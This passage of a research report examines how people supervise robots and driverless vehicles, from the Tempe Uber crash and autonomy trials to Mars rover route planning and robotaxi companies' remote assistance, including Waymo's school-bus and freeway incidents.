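The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had roughly two to four seconds to start responding, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Stopping completely was less certain, and required braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection, or within 1.9 seconds of the SUV leaving a curve, when a driver would more naturally have noticed the woman. In data from Zhang and colleagues, takeover times under partial automation averaged 2.14 seconds. Uber told operators to hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which should have made them faster.

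The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to guard against complacency. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. The vehicles had cameras facing the operator, and although supervisors rarely checked the recordings, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. It is hard to stay attentive after so many uneventful trips.

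### What improves the catch rate

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each vehicle and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the oversight failures, but it had no measurements of how well they worked.

Gaze monitoring would probably not have helped the Tempe operator at the last moment. The system in the study by Nkusi and colleagues warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds out of thirty. The operator's final glance lasted about five seconds, so a warning under the first rule would have come as she was already looking up. But that rule would have caught her 26.5-second glance on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier. Monitoring is most useful if it breaks the habit of looking away, which requires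 a company to act on the warnings. It can't detect when a driver is watching the road but doesn't realize the car needs help.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to 64.7% shorter takeover times. This is a much larger effect than the 0.58 seconds in the earlier meta-analysis, but the two used different methods, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. An alert also has to come early enough. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) proposes predicting how long a driver will need in the circumstances and adding a buffer, but nobody has yet validated the method across varied real driving. No timing rule would help while the vehicle fails to detect a problem, as happened in Tempe until 1.2 seconds before impact.

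Regular practice may help with those failures. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or time on a simulator if that was impractical. The one-second improvement between people's first and second takeovers supports this, although after one takeover, drivers may be expecting another.

Nkusi and colleagues tested something similar with a second group of 23 drivers, whose car asked them to take over five times per drive. They report that these requests helped drivers keep monitoring and respond better to the silent failure. The second group also trusted the car less, with an average score of 3.21 compared with 3.54 in the first group. But the researchers tested the two groups months apart, and the second group's trust was already lower before its first drive, so the requests can't account for the whole difference.

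A robot can also adjust to whether its supervisor is available. In *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021) used an ordinary webcam and computer vision to estimate whether a remote operator was paying attention. The robot's software used this estimate when deciding whether to change the level of autonomy, so it could avoid handing control to someone who was looking elsewhere. The operator could also change the level. In a disaster-response exploration task, this mixed-initiative control helped operators' performance and workload. Like gaze monitoring in a car, a webcam can miss inattention when a person faces the screen while thinking about something else.

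Software that switches autonomy levels can also encourage people to neglect the robot. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), people did better on the main task when the robot could switch levels, whether or not they could too, than when only they could. One participant felt able to "completely neglect the robot" because it would still do something meaningful. Such neglect is a benefit if the software notices every problem, but otherwise people catch fewer of the robot's mistakes.

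### Should designers skip supervised operation?

The case for skipping supervision is that it gives people a job they are bad at. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* warns that drivers may slip from monitoring into not driving at all, despite countermeasures. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) adds a fairness objection, that people hold drivers responsible for crashes they couldn't reasonably have avoided. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

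On this view, the crosswalk robot should ask for approval at the curb, where waiting is safe, and cross unsupervised only where its own failure rate is low enough. The company would not have to pay someone to watch the robot cross, or rely on that person to intervene in the middle of the road.

Defenders of supervision can point out that it was tried under terrible conditions in Tempe, with a lone operator whom nobody was checking. In the simulator, 20 of 22 drivers avoided a barricade that the car would have hit every time on its own. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, argues that designers wrongly treat human variability as a liability when most safety measures depend on it. A person may stop a failure that no engineer anticipated. A company also needs supervision while it is still collecting evidence that its robots are safe without it.

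Both positions are partly right, and the deciding factor is probably how much time the supervisor has to react. Supervision is reasonable if failures develop over many seconds and the supervisor has few other tasks, stays in practice and knows that someone checks their attention. It is a poor defense if failures are sudden and rare, even with a conscientious supervisor, or if the robot's planner relies on a catch rate that nobody has measured. To show with 95% confidence that a supervisor catches at least 90% of failures, a company would need to stage 29 failures and have the supervisor catch every one. It would have to spread these tests over ordinary shifts, because a supervisor who expects a test will be more alert than usual.

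## What have trials in buildings, disaster sites and space shown?

Researchers have seldom tested adjustable autonomy in conditions like those of an ordinary working shift. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers from 2010 to 2021, and only four reported field tests. They also counted 28 experiments in which people operated a robot. Half of these took place in virtual environments, 11 recruited students from the researchers' own universities, and five used members of the research team.

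### Office robots that can't press a button

The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University, which have no arms, ran for years among people at work. They escorted visitors and carried objects without anyone watching, and researchers could take control over the web if something went wrong. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that four CoBots drove 1,006 km on 12 floors of three buildings between May 2011 and November 2014. By January 2017 the total had passed 1,200 km, according to *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017).

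*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot that asked people for help riding the elevator. The robot asked someone to press the up or down button, show it on a touchscreen which elevator had arrived, and hold the door. Once inside, it asked that person to press the button for its floor and tell it when they got there. If the person named the wrong floor, the robot noticed after driving out and asked for help getting back in. Passengers were using the elevator anyway, so helping took little extra effort. The people who had ordered a delivery did the loading and unloading, and they had good reason to cooperate.

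In one trial, Rosenthal and Veloso had a CoBot wait at the elevator until someone helped it. It completed 66 tasks that involved changing floors, and help came after one minute on average. This was surprisingly quick, given that people used the elevators only once every five or ten minutes, depending on the floor. Help came quickly because people were following the robot around or taking an interest in the project. After the novelty had worn off, the robot waited an average of 190 seconds at the elevator before it went to look for someone in an office, and finding a helper then took more time. A short trial of a new robot can therefore make people look more helpful than they will be a few months later.

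As explained earlier, if people turn up at random and at a steady rate, a robot that was right to start waiting never has a reason to leave, so it needs a separate rule for when to give up. Rosenthal and Veloso took their rule from the "ski rental" problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last rents skis until the fees add up to the price of a pair, then buys. If it takes three minutes to fetch someone from an office, the robot waits three minutes and then sets off. Waiting and fetching together take at most six minutes, and the robot doesn't have to know how busy the elevator is.

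In simulations, this rule halved the number of offices the robot visited on the busier floor and cut it by 20% on the quieter one, compared with going straight to the offices. Those results look about right, because if people arrived at random, somebody would turn up within three minutes 45% of the time on the busier floor and 26% on the quieter one.

The CoBots also needed help from their developers when they lost track of where they were. In about 94% of the 3,199 deployments in the 1,000-km Challenge, no operator had to correct a robot's position, and no deployment needed more than three corrections. These figures exclude requests to people at elevators, so they don't measure how often the robots asked for help overall.

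More than 80% of the corrections came within the first 500 meters, which Biswas and Veloso attribute mostly to operators entering the wrong starting position. But the average deployment covered only about 315 meters, so many corrections would have come early anyway. When a robot needed two corrections in a row, the second usually came within 500 meters of the first, which is better evidence that operators had trouble entering the robot's position correctly.

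The group reduced the need for these corrections by switching to software that could make use of furniture missing from the map. The average distance between corrections rose from 4.8 to 8.1 km. On a floor with an open atrium full of movable tables and chairs, it rose from 0.6 to 4.4 km.

If nobody helped a CoBot, it emailed the researchers with its location and the reason it was stuck. One robot sent such an email after waiting more than five minutes at the elevators. Another time, a robot stopped because somebody had blocked the corridor with cardboard boxes. The researchers then made the robots drive more slowly past that person's office to reduce the noise. A planner that learns only from approvals, refusals and overrides could not have interpreted the boxes.

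### Steering together or taking turns

In the CoBot trials, people and robots mostly did different jobs. Telepresence robots, which carry a camera so that a distant person can look around, raise an older question: should the person and the robot steer together or take turns? *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches in two studies, each with 20 people in the final sample.

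Both studies took place in a virtual forest, which participants saw through a headset. The simulated robot could follow a path by itself but couldn't detect pools of toxic waste or people standing in the way, so the user had to keep it clear of them. The controls had a one-second delay to imitate a slow network.

In the switching condition, the user pressed a button to take over with a joystick and then gave control back. In the shared condition, the robot always drove, and the user chose how far left or right of its path it should go, up to five meters. The software then penalized routes away from that line, and the planner searched for a new path that still avoided obstacles. The researchers designed it this way because, in an earlier version, the robot returned to its own route as soon as users let go, and users felt they were "fighting against the robot".

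In the second study, participants also had to spot animals along the way. The researchers expected shared control to help more when people had something else to do.

| Measure | Study 1, shared | Study 1, switching | Study 2, shared | Study 2, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload score | 48.5 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Completion time | 283 s | 287 s | 324 s | 335 s |
| People who preferred it | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

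None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 20 people, the studies may have been too small to detect a difference. Kalliokoski and colleagues therefore also calculated that, in both studies, the workload scores were about five times as likely if the methods were equal as under the alternative the researchers specified. This is decent evidence against a large benefit from sharing, though a small one could still exist.

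Twelve of the 52 people recruited couldn't finish both drives without taking off the headset, so the sample leaves out people who tolerate virtual reality poorly. Among those who finished, people who preferred switching often said it gave them more control, while those who preferred sharing said it took less effort or made the delay easier to cope with. A telepresence robot could reasonably let users choose between the two.

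### Sixteen search missions

The Subterranean Challenge was a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams of robots searched tunnels and caves for objects. A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score in the final. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) used that team's robots to find out what the human operator contributed.

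The operator could drive a robot by hand, give it waypoints, let it act on its own or use "directed autonomy", and only the operator could change the level. Under directed autonomy, the robots explored by themselves, but the operator could assign tasks or mark areas to search first. The robots then bid among themselves for each task. This resembles the goal-biased mode that Goodrich and colleagues had only begun to design in 2001.

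Robinson and colleagues began with records of four one-hour runs in natural caves. Operators had driven robots by hand for less than nine minutes in all four runs combined, which suggested that the robots might be able to work without an operator. They then ran 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor course in Brisbane, six with an operator in charge and six in which the robots chose their own movements. Two experts, who had each done about 100 runs before, took turns as the operator. Most missions used three robots, and each course had 16 objects to find, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin that represented a survivor.

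The teams with an operator found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues report 81 for the autonomous teams, but this total appears to include two that came in after time was up. The mission records show 79 within the half hour.

| Course and operator | Found with an operator in charge | Found by autonomous robots |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
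| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |

Seven of the 11 extra objects came from one pair of missions. An added obstacle left a narrow gap on the second course, and the autonomous robots had trouble getting through it. In the matching mission, the operator intervened and the robots got through. In the other five pairs, an operator added an average of less than one object per mission. With only six pairs, it is hard to say how often robots would need this kind of help.

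The teams with an operator also covered 11% more ground. They had two emergency stops for safety and the autonomous teams had three, a difference too small to mean much.

Directing the robots seems to have left the operators less time to check what the robots had found. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when they directed the robots, and 1 minute 8 seconds when they didn't. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. They also reported significantly higher mental demand and effort when directing the robots. But the operators always directed the robots first and then watched them search the same course, so they had already seen many of the objects, which could account for some of the faster checking.

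The autonomous missions still relied on people. The robots' detectors produced many false alarms, so an operator had to confirm each find before it counted. In the competition final, teams could submit only 45 reports for 40 objects, so more than a few false reports would keep a team from reporting every object. People had also placed the radio relays in advance, and a safety observer followed each robot. In effect, the robots moved under light supervision and needed approval to report what they had found.

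After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. One said operators should "just leave them be" unless there was a clear reason to step in. But their trust had limits because they sometimes couldn't tell why the robots were doing what they did, even when it worked. One operator described an earlier cave run in which operators lost confidence in the robots and took over, causing them to roll over and damage their hardware. A planner that assumes human control always succeeds would miss this risk, which exists even with expert operators.

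### When the software can also switch

Chiou and colleagues tested letting the robot's software change the level of autonomy too. People guided a robot through a course inspired by disaster response while mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. They could drive the robot manually, or it could drive itself. The software compared the robot's progress toward the goal with the progress an expert would make, and switched levels if the robot fell too far behind.

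The better performance and lower workload already mentioned came from simulation. In the test on a physical robot, the operator and the software sometimes came into conflict over control. For example, when an operator takes over to get a better look at a doorway, the software may register this as poor progress. It would need some information about what the operator is trying to do to judge whether to switch back.

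These trials are hard to compare because researchers interpret the same measurements differently. Reinmund and colleagues found that studies had treated the number of switches between autonomy levels, or the time spent at each level, as evidence of trust, reliance on automation, or the efficiency or effectiveness of the interaction. An operator who rarely switches might trust the robot or might have stopped paying attention.

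### Calling a novice at the right moment

In the search missions, expert operators had to notice for themselves when a robot needed them. Jiang and colleagues gave mostly novice supervisors a robot that could alert them and that ran exploration software from the same CSIRO program. Each of the 20 participants supervised a Spot robot for three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts based on fixed thresholds and one with alerts from a learned policy. After an alert, the person decided whether to change the robot's level of autonomy by placing a waypoint. The robot followed any waypoint and then went back to exploring alone.

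As already described, the learned policy led to the most exploration and the lowest workload, with fewer alerts than the fixed thresholds.

The policy came from a neural network that Jiang and colleagues trained on 134 simulated missions. As mentioned earlier, the network also learned to make two predictions, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- How much progress the robot would make alone. The training examples came from periods when the robot wasn't following a person's waypoint.
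- How useful help would be. The examples came from the additional area the robot explored after past interventions.

Training the network to make these predictions pushes it to pick up on the features of a situation that matter for the decision, but the predictions don't trigger alerts directly. Analysis of the trained network showed that most alerts came when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone. Among those situations, it alerted people more often when it predicted that help would be useful. The fixed thresholds detect that the robot is stuck, but not whether a waypoint is likely to free it.

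Simulations showed that the predictions were useful but not enough by themselves. With help modeled on expert operators, the full system explored 232 square meters, compared with 220 for a version trained without the two predictions and 219 for a simple rule that used only the predictions. The rule alerted the operator when predicted solo progress fell below 0.2 and the predicted usefulness of help was above 0.2. It treats each moment separately, while the full system also learns how an alert affects the next stretch of the mission.

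Progress after an alert doesn't prove that the person helped, since a stuck robot sometimes frees itself. Jiang and colleagues therefore took 40 moments from their simulations and replayed each with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square meters more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This test is stronger than those in most studies of robot help, but the helpers were simulated.

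The results are less clear on how real people felt about the alerts. Trust averaged 3.35 without alerts, 3.73 with fixed thresholds and 3.48 with the learned policy, but these differences weren't significant. Participants rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. The robot started again about three seconds sooner after an alert from the learned policy, but this difference wasn't significant either.

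The study covered one outdoor site and one exploration task, and it included few experienced operators. The simulations assumed that people respond to alerts immediately, which real supervisors may not do. On the physical robot, the researchers compared the learned policy only with fixed thresholds and no alerts, so the evidence that it outperforms more sophisticated methods comes only from simulation. They also couldn't tell from the logs which kinds of failure the alerts helped with, such as narrow passages or the robot wandering back and forth.

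### Assembling a structure with help on call

A robot exploring alone can stop and wait, but one that gets stuck while building something with other robots can hold them up. In *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, Heger and Singh (2006) studied three robots that assembled a structure together, with a remote human who could take over parts of the work. They predicted how the team would perform using a Markov model, which gives the probability of moving from each stage of the job to the next.

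A related paper from the same group, *Coordinated Multi-Agent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006), compared manual control, full autonomy and two versions of sliding autonomy, in which control could pass between the operator and the robots during the job. The robots estimated how well they and the operator performed each subtask and used these estimates to decide when to ask for help. The researchers concluded that including a remote operator made the team more robust and efficient. They also tested how different interfaces affected the time an operator needed to understand the situation after a call for help. This time is a large part of the delay in switching control when the operator has been doing something else.

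### Driving on Mars

Engineers on Earth cannot supervise a Mars rover live, because the signal delay would make any override arrive too late to stop it from hitting a rock. They therefore choose how much freedom to give the rover before a drive begins. They can specify its movements in detail after studying images of the ground, or give it a destination and let its onboard navigation software find a safe path.

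*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the NASA rover's software checked the terrain for hazards on 88% of the 17.7 km it drove in its first Martian year. People on Earth still decided where the rover should go. Its longest stretch without a human reviewing the ground ahead was 699.9 meters. The earlier Opportunity rover evaluated the terrain itself for only about 2.4 km in 14 years.

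Software has since taken on some of the route planning that people do on Earth. In January 2026, NASA reported that Perseverance had followed routes planned by a vision-language model, Anthropic's Claude, on two drives in December 2025. The model used images and slope data from orbit to choose waypoints. Engineers reviewed the plan and tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. The rover drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10.

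Engineers approved the plans in advance, and the rover then drove without supervision. This arrangement suits Mars better than a crosswalk because the rocks don't move while the approved commands travel to the rover. The engineers also have far more time to review a plan than a supervisor who has only seconds to intervene. Two successful drives show that the process can work, but they are too few to show how often the model makes a bad plan or how many bad plans the engineers would catch.

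### Which trials put a price on help?

Rosenthal and Veloso went furthest in quantifying the burden of asking people for help. They based the penalties in their CoBot office planner on a survey of what people said they would tolerate, but did not measure how much work the interruptions disrupted.

Jiang and colleagues partly accounted for the demands that alerts place on the supervisor. Their training scores penalized unhelpful and unneeded alerts but had no term for the supervisor's time. The assembly robots based their requests on how well they and the operator were likely to perform, which compares their abilities more than it accounts for the operator's effort.

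The other trials measured human help, but their robots did not factor the burden of that help into their decisions. In the competence-aware simulations, robots weighed this burden when choosing between manual control, approval, supervision and acting alone. Biswas and Veloso counted position corrections, and Robinson and colleagues recorded interventions, response times and workload. Kalliokoski and colleagues compared workload under two control methods that left every intervention to the user. The Mars figures include the distance driven without human review but not the staff time this saved.

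## How do driverless cars and delivery robots use remote help?

Companies that run driverless vehicles use human help every day, so they must have far more records of it than any research trial. They publish little of this, but some details came out in 2026 after US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how their remote staff work.

All seven rely mainly on remote assistance rather than remote driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how this works at Aurora, a driverless-truck company. When a truck meets a situation such as an unusual road closure, it requests information or advice from a specialist, and acts on the suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe maneuver alone, such as pulling off the freeway.

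### From a car's doubt to its decision

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave a more detailed account in its own reply to Markey. A request goes through five steps:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may do this even if it could confidently proceed.
2. Software passes the question to a free assistant with the right certification. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is empty, while others require suggesting a path around an obstacle.
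3. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits. In the vast majority of cases, it resolves the question before an answer arrives.
4. The assistant replies, then returns to a shared pool to await a request from any car.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.

In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a route, but the car detected a cyclist about to enter it and waited. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room. The assistant then proposed merging back onto the road, and the car did so.

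The average request takes "a matter of seconds" from question to answer, and signal travel is only a small part of that. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A round trip to an assistant abroad therefore takes about 0.5 seconds, less than a person needs to read a question and look at the scene.

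Waymo says that none of its staff can start driving a car remotely, but they can move one in one narrow case. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained assistant in the US can prompt it to move onto the shoulder. The car goes forward a short distance at 2 mph with its steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. This is close to remote driving because a human decides when the car moves, but the speed and steering are preset, so that person controls little else.

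Waymo's most senior assistants also deal with emergencies, such as collisions. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the curb.

### How many cars can one assistant serve?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for every 43 vehicles. By November, the fleet had grown to 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, each would serve 64 vehicles. Keeping the February ratio would take about 105 assistants.

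This ratio puts an upper limit on the time assistants can spend on each ride, though it doesn't show how often the cars need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. In February, Waymo's cars provided about 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants could have spent an average of at most 106 seconds on each ride. The real figure must be lower, because assistants wait between requests and some handle emergencies.

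If each request takes ten seconds, 106 seconds would be enough for about ten requests per ride. The ratio of one assistant to 43 cars therefore doesn't show whether cars request help several times on every trip or hardly ever.

A fleet operator also has to cope when many cars need help at once. The robotaxi company Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or offers fewer rides. Taking cars out of service reduces new requests for help, which prevents the kind of runaway queue described earlier.

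### What the seven companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, compares the companies' replies. The table combines those findings with details from the letters.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Location | Driver's license | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Withheld |
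| May Mobility | Suggest or approve maneuvers | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve plans or suggest paths | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Advise | US | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise; drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US | Withheld |
| Waymo | Advise; move a stopped car at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
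| Zoox | Advise | US | US | 333 ms at worst |

May Mobility and Motional come closest to having cars wait for a person's approval before acting. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends a remote operator a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car checks again that the maneuver is safe before starting it. If remote help can't solve the problem, the car stays in a minimal risk condition, and Motional may send someone to it.

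Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that permits remote driving beyond a small preset movement. Its staff may take control only when the car is stationary or nearly so, and only after every other option has failed. Tesla allows this so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Aurora rules out remote driving partly for security, so that attackers have no remote steering control to exploit. Tesla relies instead on encryption, login checks and limits on speed and acceleration.

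Senator Markey criticized Waymo most for its staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its assistants. They need a Philippine driver's license but not an American one, and his office argues that the rules of the road differ. Waymo replied that it trains them on local US rules, checks their driving records and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the US. It also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its program against an industry guideline in 2025.

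The report also criticizes the signal delays, arguing that milliseconds matter when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation. This argument is much stronger for remote driving than for remote assistance. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. If a car needed advice to avoid a crash, an answer that took several seconds would usually come too late even with no signal delay. Waymo says its requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions, which the car has to do alone.

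Working conditions vary too. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Several companies audit their staff's answers, but none of the seven gave an error rate in its letter, so readers cannot tell whether these differences affect the quality of help.

### Should companies publish how often vehicles ask?

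Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how many remote assistance sessions they have per mile or per trip, and in what share of those sessions the human's input changed the vehicle's plan. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about how autonomous their vehicles are.

The companies give two main reasons for not disclosing how often their cars request remote help. One is that the rate would show competitors how well the technology works. The other is that it would mislead people. May Mobility pointed out that companies have no standard way of counting requests, so their figures wouldn't be comparable. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, because the cars often ask as a precaution and then resolve the question themselves.

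Waymo's argument is a good reason not to judge a car only by how often it asks for help. If a car sends 100 questions and resolves 90 before anyone replies, a company that counts questions would report ten times as many events as one that counts answers. But the senator also asked how often human input changed the vehicle's plan, and that figure avoids most of this problem. A company could publish it with a definition, along with how often its cars rejected human advice.

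Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and that by 2026 the share had dropped to about 6%. The drop suggests that its cars got better at passing obstacles, but it doesn't show that they need less help overall, since the share would also fall if other kinds of requests became more common.

### The school bus in Austin

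On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

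After three other cars had passed the bus, the Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and another car followed. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The car stopped correctly and sent the right question to a human assistant. It would have obeyed the law if it had waited, but the assistant's wrong answer led it to proceed. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The assistant was in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented the mistake. A short connection delay probably doesn't explain it either, because several cars passed the signaling bus before the assistant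 replied.

The incident also shows a limit to the car's ability to reject advice. A car can refuse a path that leads toward a cyclist its sensors have detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a factual question it asked because it was unsure.

The car could still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 90% sure the bus is signaling, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is signaling is

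$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.99}\approx 8\%$$

That is far too high when the car could wait another minute. If a second assistant also said no, the chance would fall to about 0.1%, provided the two made mistakes independently. They might not if both were watching the same unclear video. A simpler rule would be for the car to wait whenever it suspects that a bus is signaling, whatever an assistant says.

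Waymo had already tried to fix how its cars behave around school buses. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo told the US road-safety regulator in its filing for a December 2025 recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus but drove on before it had finished signaling. All the affected cars had received new software by the time of that filing, about a month before the January incident.

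The software update therefore didn't prevent a violation when a human gave the wrong answer. Waymo says in its letter that it decertifies assistants immediately after a mistake and retrains them before they return to live work. That may keep one person from repeating an error, but it doesn't help the car detect a wrong answer from someone else. The violations also continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo illegally passed another Austin school bus on March 25.

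### The closed freeway lanes

In the freeway incidents, the cars entered places they should have avoided, and there is no public evidence that they requested remote help first. Waymo described the early cases in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

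Waymo blamed two faults. The cars sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The filing doesn't mention any requests for help before the cars entered the zones, or any advice from staff. This is consistent with the faults Waymo described, because a car that doesn't recognize a closure won't request help with it, and Waymo's assistants don't watch cars that haven't requested help. The software in the fatal Tempe crash had a similar weakness.

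One report suggests a human was involved in the May incidents. A passenger posted a video of a car driving through cones and past trucks. SFist (2026) reported that a second video showed a remote Waymo operator taking over the car beforehand. Nobody has confirmed the takeover, and it conflicts with Waymo's statement that it has no remote drivers. The video may show an assistant giving advice, which a passenger could easily mistake for remote driving.

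Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips after the May incidents, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and began to resume freeway service on June 25. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had already entered a construction zone, which could reduce the danger but would not prevent the car from entering.

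The problem returned in the fall. According to Rivers, Waymo's cars had eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

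On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The DMV told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the latest incidents came after incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, but it suspended freeway trips in its other cities too. The California ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

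Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls on November 20. One covers closed freeway lanes. The other covers cars that failed to stay stopped while police directed traffic by hand, a fault similar to setting off too soon at a school bus. Waymo had fixed that fault in software before filing the recall. As of November 30, its only remedy for the closed lanes was to keep cars off freeways.

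Waymo and the DMV stopped the cars from driving themselves on freeways but still allowed it on city streets, which in competence-aware planning is a change to the cars' autonomy profile. This is a sensible response to a fault that the cars can't detect, because it doesn't depend on a car noticing that it needs help. But Waymo had made a similar change in May and reversed it within six weeks, so its grounds for lifting that restriction were evidently too weak.

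Waymo said in May that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 11 incidents in 40 days would be about one per 36,000 passes. But the daily figure includes construction zones other than freeway closures. Freeway closures are probably a small and unusually dangerous share of the total, so the failure rate there could be much higher.

The incidents also came in groups, with seven cars entering closed lanes on one day and five on another. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so one badly marked closure can affect every car that arrives. If those cars had flagged the situation as uncertain, they might all have requested help at about the same time. Staffing calculations that assume requests arrive independently would then underestimate the wait.

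### What delivery robots' numbers measure

Sidewalk delivery robots move slowly and can usually stop safely, so they can wait longer for help than a car on a freeway can. Their companies tend to publicize how rarely the robots need it. According to unconfirmed reports, Woowa Brothers' delivery robots in Seoul cover 99.2% of their distance without help, and each operator handles more than 20 robots, up from two or three. In December 2026, the American company Serve Robotics reportedly claimed that it had cut interventions by one third.

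These figures measure different things. Suppose three robots each travel 10 km. The first needs a person to drive it once, for 80 meters. The second needs a person to drive it 16 times, for five meters each time. The third never needs a driver, but waits for approval at 40 road crossings. Assume that the robots move at one meter per second, each switch to manual control takes 15 seconds, and each approval takes five seconds.

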